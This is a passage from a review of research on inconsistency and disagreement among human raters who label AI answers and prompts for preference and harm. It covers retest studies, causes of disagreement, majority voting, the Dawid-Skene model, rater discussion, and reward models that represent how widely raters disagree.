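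### How Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency

The researchers had no large purpose-built retest, so they searched two existing datasets for repeats and near-repeats.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records conversations between about 1,400 people and 21 language models. Each person typed a prompt, saw answers from up to four models and rated every answer on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show the number. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn for the person to rate. Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They acknowledge that a slider adds some noise to each person's scores because it demands more thought than a simple choice.

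The other dataset has ratings of prompts rather than answers. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. The researchers gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and a request for help with child trafficking as an example of 100. Most of the prompts are deliberately borderline.

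To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues converted each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. They set the cut-off at 0.90 for PRISM and 0.70 for PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a person inconsistent if the person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, which they say is larger than about one standard deviation of the shifts within a person's own ratings.

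By this measure, 136 of the similar pairs of PRISM ratings (19.9%) were inconsistent, with an average gap of 34 points. In PluriHarms, 91 of the 100 raters were inconsistent at least once.

### Identical answers with different scores

Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had the same answer both times. In the other 71, the rater had given different scores to different answers, as instructed. The researchers then also required both answers to come from the same model, which left 44 cases in which one person gave identical material scores 15 to 90 points apart.

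In the most extreme example, a person typed "Hello", the model replied with a friendly greeting and an offer of help, and the person scored this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no preference that would explain these scores, so they classified them as a non-attitude. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The researchers called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind.

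In one case, a model only repeated the user's question, and the same rater gave the reply scores of 47 and 1. They classed this as a measurement artifact, since the higher score suggests that the rater hadn't read the reply. They considered only one case a genuine but unsettled preference. In that case, a model agreed that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, and one rater gave the reply scores of 63 and 85.

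They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes (57%), 14 as constructed preferences (32%), 4 as artifacts (9%) and 1 as genuine (2%). These cases were selected for large inconsistencies, so the 57% doesn't apply to PRISM's ratings as a whole or to preference labels in general. The researchers say their method can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings.

The classification also depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. They coded each case by the type of content, the quality of the answer, the pattern of scores, whether criteria conflicted, and whether they could imagine someone having a stable preference about it. Greetings and other generic exchanges counted towards a non-attitude, while value-laden questions counted towards a constructed preference. All 18 generic cases were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 4 value-laden cases were. The researchers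 take this as evidence that the categories capture something real, but their coding rules already made that result likely.

These cases also probably don't measure stability over time, although the paper describes them that way. According to Kirk and colleagues, when one person scored identical answers, those answers were responses to the same prompt. In many of the 44 cases, the rater may therefore have seen the two copies side by side and scored them differently, perhaps because the task seemed to call for a choice. Even repeats in separate conversations would usually have been close together in time, since the whole study took participants 70 minutes on average. Kirk and colleagues used the duplicated answers to help decide how large a gap in scores is meaningful, and they recommend treating gaps below a threshold of 5 to 10 points as ties.

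A rater who gives identical answers different scores may be just as inconsistent when scoring different answers. The contradictory scores wouldn't directly harm a reward model that learns from pairs. The model gives both copies the same score whichever one the rater preferred, so the label doesn't affect its training.

### Why the inconsistency rate is 19.9% in one place and 56.4% in another

In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues calculate each person's own inconsistency rate and report a median of 56.4% for PRISM, almost three times the 19.9% in the main text. The rates differ mainly because they use different sets of pairs, about 683 in the main text and 43,933 in the appendix. The averaging method explains little of the gap, because the appendix's pooled rate, which gives more weight to people with many pairs, is still 54.9% at the same 0.90 cut-off.

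The larger set probably consists mostly of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM contains 42,306 pairs in which one person rated two models' answers to one opening prompt, which is close to the size of the appendix's set. Such answers count as similar in a test that compares prompts, even if one is much better than the other, so a rater can score them 80 and 40 without being inconsistent.

Another result in the appendix supports this reading. The inconsistency rate stays between 54% and 55% as the researchers raise the similarity cut-off from 0.60 to 1.00, which they present as a sign that the finding is robust. But if the rate measured unstable judgements of equivalent material, it should fall as the material becomes more alike, whereas it would stay flat if the gaps came mainly from differences between the answers.

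The 56.4% is therefore best read as how often people score two answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The 19.9% has the same problem to a lesser degree, since more than half of its inconsistent pairs also involve different answers. The three-day retest, though small, is better evidence of the test-retest error rate, which neither figure measures.

### The same request in different words

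In PluriHarms, the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged the two prompts equally harmful in three pairs and decided which was more harmful in each of the other four.

The largest gap between one rater's two scores came from a pair of prompts about a nuclear reactor. The rater gave 100 to a prompt asking how to override the boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to one asking how to raise the power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Across the three pairs of equivalent prompts, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%.

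| Pair judged equivalent | Average harm scores | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Reverse-engineering an app for security research | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The Goldman Sachs prompts are two different harmless questions, so the test of whether rewording affects scores depends on the other two pairs. In those pairs, 42 of 181 raters (23%) gave scores more than 30 points apart.

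The reactor prompts may also differ in ways that raters reasonably care about. People scored the first one 15 points higher on average, and random changes of mind would not produce that gap. Li and colleagues had an AI model write eleven versions of each original prompt, ranging from benign to plainly harmful, and allowed up to two versions of the same original into the final set. Similar prompts in PluriHarms can therefore be deliberately different in how harmful they are. The app prompts are better evidence of instability, because their average scores are almost the same even though many individuals scored one very differently from the other.

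Even there, the change in wording may not have caused the difference in scores. Nobody scored the same prompt twice, so the data can't show how much a rater's scores would have differed with identical wording. If 22% of raters would also have changed their scores by more than 30 points on an exact repeat, the rewording had no effect on that percentage. A better experiment would give some raters the same prompt again and others a reworded version, then compare how much the scores changed in each group.

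For the four pairs that the researchers judged to differ in harm, 7.9% of ratings went in the wrong direction by more than 15 points. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, though they say confusion about the scale could also explain this one. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which were worse.

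Ghafouri and colleagues added a survey of 15 people, who scored two pairs of reworded harm prompts. The average score shifted by 17.7 points between versions, a statistically significant effect for one pair. Two participants (about 13%) shifted by 15 points or more. It is hard to see how the average could shift so much when so few individuals did, and the survey is too small to be conclusive anyway.

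Researchers also need to show the same person a pair of answers in both orders to find out which choices the order decided. In the advertising study discussed earlier, Ai and colleagues randomized which version people saw first. This stops a preference for the first position from favouring one advertisement placement on average, but it doesn't identify the individual choices that depended on order.

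### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters judge prompts to be less harmful. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If this is right, unstable labels make a safety dataset more permissive, rather than only adding noise that cancels out.

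But this result is based on ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same prompt. The researchers grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, then divided the variance of a person's scores within a theme by the variance expected for a random selection of prompts that the person had rated. They call this an inconsistency ratio, although the prompts in a theme can be very different and may deserve different scores.

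Suppose five prompts about self-harm range from a request for safety advice to a request for instructions. A strict rater scores them 85, 90, 95, 100 and 100, and a lenient one scores them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each rater could repeat their own scores a week later. The variances of these scores are 34 and 800. If each rater's scores have a variance of 1,000 across random prompts, their inconsistency ratios are 0.03 and 0.80. The lenient rater seems far less consistent only because the strict rater's scores are bunched at the top of the scale. At least part of the reported correlation could arise this way, even if lenient raters are no less stable.

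The paper says that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers simulated panels of five raters and used a score of 50 as the line between harmless and harmful. According to the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine both counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%, but only the first count measures the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters.

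Removing any half of the raters would change some verdicts, because many of the prompts are borderline. If 52 of 100 raters consider a prompt harmful, more than a quarter of randomly chosen halves will have a majority who don't. The study doesn't report how many verdicts change when a random half is removed, so it is unclear how many of the 17 changes are related to inconsistency. The researchers leave open whether such filtering would improve a trained model.

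The study also found almost no relationship between raters' inconsistency ratios and their demographics, politics or psychological traits, so a developer probably couldn't use a background questionnaire to find people with a low ratio, whatever the ratio measures. The ratios also didn't divide people into separate groups of good and bad raters.

### Inattention and other explanations

The simplest rival explanation is inattention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that PluriHarms excluded raters who failed attention checks and that the rest could tell clearly harmful prompts from clearly harmless ones. This rules out raters who ignored the task altogether, but not occasional careless mistakes across 150 prompts. A rater who makes such mistakes on 5% of prompts will make at least one in nearly 10% of pairs.

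The differences between the pairs are better evidence for the authors' view. Only 5% of raters gave very different scores to the two Goldman Sachs questions, compared with 22% to 24% for the reactor and app prompts. Random slips should affect all three pairs about equally. Raters seem to have been less consistent when they had reason to be unsure, as one would expect if they were forming a view on the spot. The authors make a similar argument from the types of content in their 44 PRISM cases, but this argument is weaker because they used content type to classify the cases.

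Another objection is that reward modelling already allows for noise and could model it in more detail. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic, but argue that wording and task design push labels in particular directions, which a model that assumes random errors won't capture. Developers would need to know which influences to include, and the researchers suggest using behavioural science to identify them.

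They also address the fact that models trained on these labels work well in practice. The errors might be harmless in ordinary use, or the training might pick out the reliable patterns despite them. Human evaluations of the finished models might also share the faults of the training labels and so fail to expose them. They cannot tell from their data which of these possibilities is correct.

### What it would cost to add repeats

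Measuring test-retest agreement adds little to the cost of collecting labels. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. In their example, five raters each label 2,000 items at $0.50 a label. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 labels and raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250.

If raters made the same choice again 68% of the time, 500 repeats would be enough to estimate that rate to within about 4 points, compared with within 10 points in the three-day retest. Each rater would have 100 repeats, enough to estimate their own rate to within about 9 points. The researchers say that 15 to 20 repeats per person can give a reliable estimate, but with 20 repeats of two-way choices, the margin of error is about 20 points. A developer who dropped or paid raters based on so few repeats would often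 be responding to chance differences.

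## Studies of why raters disagree and how disagreements are settled

A retest can show that two raters who disagreed would each make the same choice again, but not why they chose differently. To learn why, researchers have to read the answers they disagreed on.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for two datasets that consist mostly of real users' requests. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, people score each answer separately, so the researchers treated the difference between a person's two scores as a preference. They used about 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out for disagreement.

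Raters preferred different answers, and at least one had more than a slight preference, on about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Independent mistakes could produce rates this high. If every pair had a better answer and each of four raters chose the worse one 12% of the time, they would split on 40% of pairs (1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴). But raters strongly preferred opposite answers on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, which is harder to explain as mistakes.

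### What raters split over

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they assigned the same causes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares of pairs with each cause add up to about 160%.

| Cause | Example of a pair that split raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
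|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes itself and the other shows a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings for a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the style of the nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
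| Complexity | A more or a less technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Asked for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one model rejects the idea and the other lists some | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | One model says it can't evaluate a garbled sum and the other tries | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | One model refuses to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
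| Two kinds of refusal | Two models object in different ways to a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | Asked how to find a generator of a group of integers, one model offers a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. "Errors" in the list are faults in the model's answer, which one rater may notice and another miss. The list has no category for raters who misread the question or clicked the wrong button, so the coding could not have found many such cases. Almost any two answers also differ in length or format, whether or not that affected the raters' choices. The coders could have tested whether these differences are more common where raters disagree by also reading pairs on which everyone agreed,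 without knowing which were which.

The coders agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement, with a kappa of 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other. The list is a good guide to what raters might be disagreeing about, but it gives only a rough idea of how often each cause occurs.

### When several answers are acceptable

Four labels per pair are too few to show whether opinion is evenly split or one rater disagrees with the rest. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, therefore collected 25 labels per item for Infinity-Chat, their dataset of open-ended requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". For each of 50 requests, raters scored 15 answers from 1 to 5 and compared ten pairs of answers, giving 31,250 labels in total.

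The research-report experts' ratings left open whether disagreement is spread evenly over all pairs or concentrated in some. In Infinity-Chat, at least, it is concentrated. The amount of disagreement varied widely from pair to pair, and on some pairs the labels were spread almost evenly over all the options, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other. If each rater had an 83% chance of picking the favoured answer on every pair, nearly all pairs would split 25 raters roughly 21 to 4.

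Jiang and colleagues also found that the scores of reward models and other AI evaluators tracked people's average ratings less well on answers of similar quality and on answers that divided people. Some of this drop would occur with any evaluator. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, the average of 25 ratings has a standard error of about 0.2. Among answers whose averages lie between 3.8 and 4.2, much of the ranking is therefore due to chance, which no model could predict.

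Forcing raters to choose one answer also hides cases where they would accept either. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not and gave a reason. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. For a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would discard the second.

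On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority support. The researchers call this hidden consensus, but random acceptance would produce about the same figure. Participants accepted the answer in 625 of 963 votes (65%). If each vote were independently an acceptance with 65% probability, an answer would win at least two of its three votes 72% of the time, and at least two of the three answers would do so on 80% of prompts.

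The paper's other evidence has a similar problem. The most popular answer was A on 57 prompts, B on 36 and C on 14, although B had the most acceptances overall. But 44 prompts had a tie for first place, so A's lead may be largely due to how the researchers broke ties. The written explanations are more convincing, since they show people accepting different answers for coherent reasons. The study also shows that people accepted more than one answer 70% of the time, and that a forced choice would still have recorded a single winner in those cases.

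### Which disagreements adjudication can fix

Adjudication is any procedure that turns conflicting labels on one item into a single recorded result. Whether it can produce the right result depends on why the raters disagreed.

| Cause | What happened | What can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater misses a wrong figure or misreads the prompt | A vote, another rater, a reviewer or a discussion |
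| Unclear instructions | One rater takes "helpful" to mean brief and another takes it to mean thorough | Clearer instructions, followed by new labels |
| Underspecified prompt | Raters guess differently at what the user wanted | Asking the user, or a rule for ambiguous requests |
| Taste or values | Raters understand both answers and want different things | Nothing: adjudication only decides whose preference counts |

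The first and last rows correspond to the distinction Kraus and Kroll (2025) draw between noise and signal in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*. They place tasks on a scale. At one end are tasks such as counting how often a name appears in a document, where any disagreement is a mistake. At the other are tasks such as identifying sexist language, where people draw on their own beliefs and experience, and researchers should record the disagreement. Kraus and Kroll add that raters make ordinary mistakes on subjective tasks too, so researchers can't treat every dissenting label as a considered view.

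Unclear instructions are often the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In *FactPICO* (2024), a study of plain-language summaries of medical research, evaluators at first agreed poorly on 30 documents. Agreement improved a good deal after the researchers rewrote the instructions in more detail, though not on questions about a trial's population and outcomes. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three raters discussed an item they disagreed on and could leave only after one of them had proposed a guideline for future raters. The researchers added five of these guidelines to a task on toxic comments and six to one on word similarity.

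More detailed rules can also raise agreement while making labels less valid. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers' definitions produced high agreement, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

All four causes of disagreement can affect a single pair of answers. In the loan example, one rater may prefer the short answer because the long one quotes an outdated interest rate, and another because they dislike headings. A third may have no preference, as with the non-attitudes discussed earlier, and pick the short answer anyway. Their labels would be identical despite these differences, so it is worth asking raters for a short explanation, at least when they disagree.

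Developers also have to decide what role raters play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who stand in for the designers, raters who provide evidence and raters who have authority of their own. OpenAI's InstructGPT is an example of the first, since its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". Designers can overrule raters who stand in for them. If raters provide evidence, their reliability should decide how much weight they get. But if raters have authority because the model will affect people like them, a dissenter isn't wrong just because they were outvoted, and overruling them needs a political justification.

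### Votes, extra raters and senior reviewers

If three raters are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote is right on about 90% of pairs. A developer can get the same result with fewer labels by asking two raters and calling a third only if they disagree, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two match. The first two would disagree on 32% of pairs, so each pair would need an average of 2.32 labels instead of 3. The third rater should not see the earlier votes, or the labels will no longer be independent.

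If a senior reviewer who is right 90% of the time settles the disagreements instead, accuracy rises to about 93%. The reviewer never sees the 4% of pairs on which both raters made the same mistake. This estimate is also optimistic, because pairs that split ordinary raters are probably harder for the reviewer too.

On matters of taste, the result of these procedures depends heavily on who is asked. If 60% of people prefer short answers, a majority of a randomly drawn panel of three will prefer the long one 35% of the time. If a senior reviewer settles disagreements, that person's taste would decide every split pair. The dataset would look tidier, and a reward model might learn the reviewer's preferences quite accurately.

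### The Dawid-Skene model

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for weighting raters by accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. It assumes that every item has one true label and that raters make mistakes independently, each at their own rate. The method starts with a guess at the labels, uses it to estimate each rater's accuracy, uses those accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

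To work through one round by hand, suppose Ana, Ben and Cal compare the same ten pairs of answers. They all agree on three pairs. Ana disagrees with the other two on one pair, Ben on three and Cal on three. The full model estimates each rater's error rate separately for each true label, but this example gives each rater a single error rate and assumes at the start that answers A and B are equally likely to be better.

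The majority vote is the first guess. Ana agrees with it on nine pairs out of ten, and Ben and Cal each agree with it on seven, so their estimated accuracies are 90%, 70% and 70%. A vote from someone with accuracy p multiplies the odds for their choice by p / (1 − p), which is 9 for Ana and 2.33 each for Ben and Cal.

On the pair where Ana disagrees with the other two raters, the odds that she is right are 9 / (2.33 × 2.33), or 1.65. That is a probability of 62%, so the model's output is her answer rather than the majority's.

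| Votes | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 3 | 98% |
| Ben alone against Ana and Cal | 3 | 90% |
| Cal alone against Ana and Ben | 3 | 90% |
| Ana alone against Ben and Cal | 1 | 38% |

The next round uses these probabilities instead of treating the majority as certainly right. Ana's expected number of correct choices is 0.62 + 6 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.98, or about 9.0 out of 10. Ben's and Cal's estimated accuracies fall from 70% to 63%, so the model gives even more weight to Ana's lone vote.

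In this example, further rounds push Ana's estimated accuracy towards 100% and the others' towards 60%, until the model's answers match Ana's. Ben and Cal agree with each other on only four of the ten pairs, fewer than the five expected from coin flips, and the model accounts for this by treating Ana as always right. Ten pairs are far too few to justify that, so in practice the method needs many items that several people have judged.

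Differences in taste are a more serious problem, and more data will not solve it. Suppose six of ten raters like short answers, four like long ones, and each picks their preferred length 90% of the time. The model can fit the votes very well by treating the short answer as better, the six as 90% accurate and the four as 10% accurate. A vote from a rater with 10% accuracy then counts as strong evidence for the answer they rejected, so the four raters' votes for long answers would count in favor of short ones.

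### OpenAI's summarization study

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used both votes and discussion to handle disagreements in an OpenAI project that trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They defined a good summary as one they judged to be good, and hired labelers because they couldn't compare enough summaries themselves. Before writing the instructions, they compared many summaries and talked through disagreements with a few labelers.

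The instructions for labelers comparing summaries list six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and give more weight to those near the top, but they include no firm rule for trading one quality against another. In one pair that the researchers chose as a hard case, the post is by someone who is nervous about shopping for a wedding dress and fears crying in front of a future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose a summary that covers more of the post but says, inaccurately, that the writer doubts whether to try on dresses. Three chose an accurate summary that mentions only the fear of crying and causing offence. All seven may have read carefully and followed the instructions.

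Across the training data, two labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. A labeler agreed with a researcher 72% of the time on the comparisons that several labelers had judged. The majority of three labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. If the researcher's label were always right and each labeler independently matched it 72% of the time, the majority would match it 81% of the time (0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28).

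The missing four points could come partly from noise in the researchers' own labels, rather than entirely from mistakes that the labelers shared. On another set of comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time. If one summary in each pair is better and everyone's mistakes are independent, a researcher who agrees with colleagues at that rate picks the better summary 84% of the time. A labeler would have to pick it about 82% of the time to match a researcher on 72% of pairs.

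The majority vote of three such labelers is right on 92% of pairs. It matches a researcher's label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.84 + 0.08 × 0.16). The observed agreement is 77%, so independent errors and noise in the researchers' labels explain almost all of the result.

Other explanations are possible, and the published percentages aren't enough to tell them apart. The 73% comes from different comparisons, and the researchers may have been more consistent on the ones used for the vote. Some pairs may have had no better summary, in which case adding votes would not help. The labelers may also have shared a preference that the researchers did not.

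Stiennon and colleagues mostly collected one label per pair, to cover as many pairs as possible. Three labels on one pair cost about as much as one label on each of three pairs, and a reward model can average out some mistakes across pairs. Their attempts to clean the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels given with low confidence were less useful than others but still worth keeping, and removing the raters who agreed least with the researchers didn't help.

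Discussion seems to have had a much larger effect than voting. Researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed on these comparisons before discussing them, so the size of the increase is unclear.

The 95% also doesn't show that the labels became more accurate. Suppose two researchers each find the better summary 84% of the time. Before discussion, both are right on about 70% of pairs, both are wrong on 3%, and they disagree on 27%. If discussion always leads them to the better summary, their joint labels are right on 97% of pairs. But if one always defers to the other, perhaps because the other is more senior or argues better, the joint labels are right on only 84%, the same as one researcher working alone. Agreement is 100% in both cases. A real discussion probably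 falls in between, and may also reveal that the two had read the instructions differently.

### Experiments on discussion among raters

Some studies have tried to limit or measure deference. In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), online workers labelled texts on their own and marked the evidence for their choice. The system then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Each group discussed the case by text over two rounds, under pseudonyms. Finally, each worker privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable", and learned the others' final choices only afterwards.

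The workers could also choose from six sources of disagreement, including a fuzzy definition, missing context, an easily missed detail and personal taste. One task was to detect sarcasm in reviews, and the other, which had some known answers, was to say whether a text expressed a relation, such as that a person had lived in a place. Schaekermann and colleagues found that the chance of resolving a disagreement depended on its cause and on the quality of the discussion, and that discussion could improve accuracy.

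*Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 21 relation items with known answers from the 2018 data and found that accuracy rose only slightly, from 47.2% before discussion to 48.9% after it. Accuracy was so low partly because workers had disagreed about these items.

Khadar and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which each person discussed their labels with a chatbot instead of other workers. The chatbot asked for evidence and counter-evidence but was told not to argue for a label. Accuracy on the 21 relation items rose from 53.5% to 64.8%, but the data contain only 71 labels on these items, so the net gain was eight correct labels. The comparison with the 2018 groups wasn't randomized either, so differences between the participants may explain some of the result.

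The chatbot mostly led people to decide that a text did not express the relation, but it didn't simply push everyone towards one label. After people used it, nine more labels were right on texts where that was the correct answer, and only one more was wrong on texts where it wasn't. On the sarcasm task, people changed about as many labels as in the earlier group discussions.

Confidence rose much more than accuracy. The share of labels that people were "very sure" of rose from 57.5% to 85.3% across the two tasks. The chatbot's most common type of message approved the person's label, and one participant felt more confident because the chatbot had "understood the distinction". The sarcasm task had no answer key, so nobody can tell how much of this confidence was justified there. A developer who gives more weight to confident labels would have to separate labels given before such a conversation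 from those given after it.

Raters may also agree more after reconsidering their answers without any discussion. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people answered questions and then revised their own answers, and agreement increased on all three tasks. An experiment on discussion therefore needs a control group whose members reconsider their answers alone.

*Cicero* (2018) tested whether discussion made workers more accurate when they later worked alone. After the main task, workers labelled four new relation items by themselves. Those who had discussed earlier items were right 73.9% of the time, compared with 69.3% for those who had only reconsidered their answers and 66.7% for those who had done neither. The differences were not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether discussion had any lasting effect.

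New items help test whether discussion has given raters a shared standard, because nobody can defer to a colleague's view of an item they haven't discussed. The evaluators in *FactPICO* discussed documents they had strongly disagreed on, then independently labelled 15 new ones. Agreement on the new documents was significantly higher than on all 75 that two people had labelled. This suggests that the evaluators had learned a shared standard, although the new documents may have been easier.

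In *DeliChess* (2026), twelve trainees labelled 34 messages from group discussions of chess puzzles and matched the reference labels 65.4% of the time on average. After they saw the reference labels and revised their own, they matched 92.3% of the time. According to the paper, the second figure measures how the trainees responded to the reference labels rather than how reliable they are independently.

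*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) reports similar evidence from AI raters. Groups of three language models rated research papers, discussed them and agreed on a rating. The agreed ratings predicted human reviewers' verdicts better than the pooled individual ratings did. The models' private ratings also improved after the discussion, so they had not merely gone along with the group. People may not behave the same way, since a paid rater may have reasons to please a colleague or finish early that a model lacks.

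Discussion can correct mistakes when people have evidence to point to, but the experiments with known answers are small and have mixed results. None measured whether discussion makes preference labels on long open-ended answers more valid.

### Keeping disagreement or forcing one label

A majority label doesn't show how close the vote was. If three of five raters prefer answer A, the label is the same as if all five did. Zhang and colleagues found that one reward model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores, scored pairs that raters strongly disagreed on more like pairs they agreed on than like ties. The average gap between the model's scores for the two answers was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the better one, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie.

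Training on every individual label did not solve the problem. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can represent an even split between raters only by giving both answers the same score, as it would if everyone found them equally good.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a mean and a spread for each answer's score. They counted a difference of less than 0.5 points between two answers' scores as a tie, and one of more than 1.5 points as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.4, about 79% of raters would call the pair a tie and almost none would have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% would call it a tie, and 45% would strongly prefer one answer or the other.

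On MultiPref, this model predicted individual raters' choices as accurately as a standard one (66.4% against 66.3%) and was somewhat better at identifying divisive pairs. Given one pair on which raters strongly disagreed and one on which they agreed, it would rate the first as more divisive about 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model and 50% for guessing. A developer who relied on it to find contested pairs would still make many mistakes.

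Forced labels also affect how developers test finished models. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref's diverging pairs, about as often as on pairs where raters agreed. They also used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an AI judge. On 21 of these, some models complied with the request and others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. A developer with a cautious policy would lose points on all 21, even though people disagree about which answer is better.

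Much disagreement is error, which is one reason to settle on a single label. The three research-report experts split on about 42% of pairs, and ordinary mistakes alone could explain that rate. A developer who keeps all such splits as legitimate perspectives may preserve many mistakes. Three labels are also too few to estimate how opinion divides on any one pair.

A deployed chatbot also has to choose between some responses. It can mention two interpretations of a question or ask which one the user meant, but it can't both refuse a dangerous request and carry it out. The developer needs a policy for such requests, and a distribution of raters' opinions doesn't supply one. On factual questions, a model should not learn to give a wrong answer some of the time because many people believe it.

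Keeping each person's labels separate would let a model adapt to individual users. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, had ten people choose what a robot should do in each of 1,800 scenes. Participants could choose several actions if they liked them equally, and they picked an average of 2.24 from five reasonable options. Models predicted a person's choices better when given information about that person, such as personality and trust in robots. One model's score rose from 64.1 to 73.9 out of 100. But the higher score uses whichever profile setting worked best for each person, and picking the best of several results raises a score even if the profiles are useless. The researchers also chose people who were unlike one another, so the differences between them are weak evidence of how much ordinary users vary.

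Developers can store every label with the rater's reasons and decide later whether to combine the labels. If they keep only the winning label, they can't recover the minority views. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes a procedure of this kind for judging public spaces. It keeps people's independent ratings as well as the judgements they reach after a group discussion, which were not simply averages of the individual scores. If people still disagree after the discussion, the organisers record the disagreement and use it to limit what a model trained on the ratings may be used for.

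## Trials of rater training, screening, question format and pay

Developers can also try to prevent disagreements by training and screening raters, asking a different kind of question or changing what they pay for. Experiments that randomly assign raters to different procedures would provide the strongest evidence, but they are rare for preference labels. Many common procedures are based on before-and-after comparisons or habit.

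### A calibration round, step by step

Rater calibration gets raters to apply the same criteria and scale in the same way. It starts with written guidelines. For questions like the one about the loan, these might require raters to check any interest rate in an answer and to prefer the shorter answer if both give the same advice.

Each rater then labels the same practice items alone. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of AI advice, two raters scored the same 10 answers from 0 to 3 on up to three qualities, and had to justify every 0 or 3 in writing. They then compared scores, discussed every gap of two points or more, and agreed how to handle recurring ambiguities. They also looked for habits such as consistently scoring one quality too low.

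Raters can compare their labels with one another, as in that study, or with reference labels that experts have already settled. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), a new annotator labelled 60 items from earlier pilot rounds and discussed the differences with one of the original annotators until they agreed.

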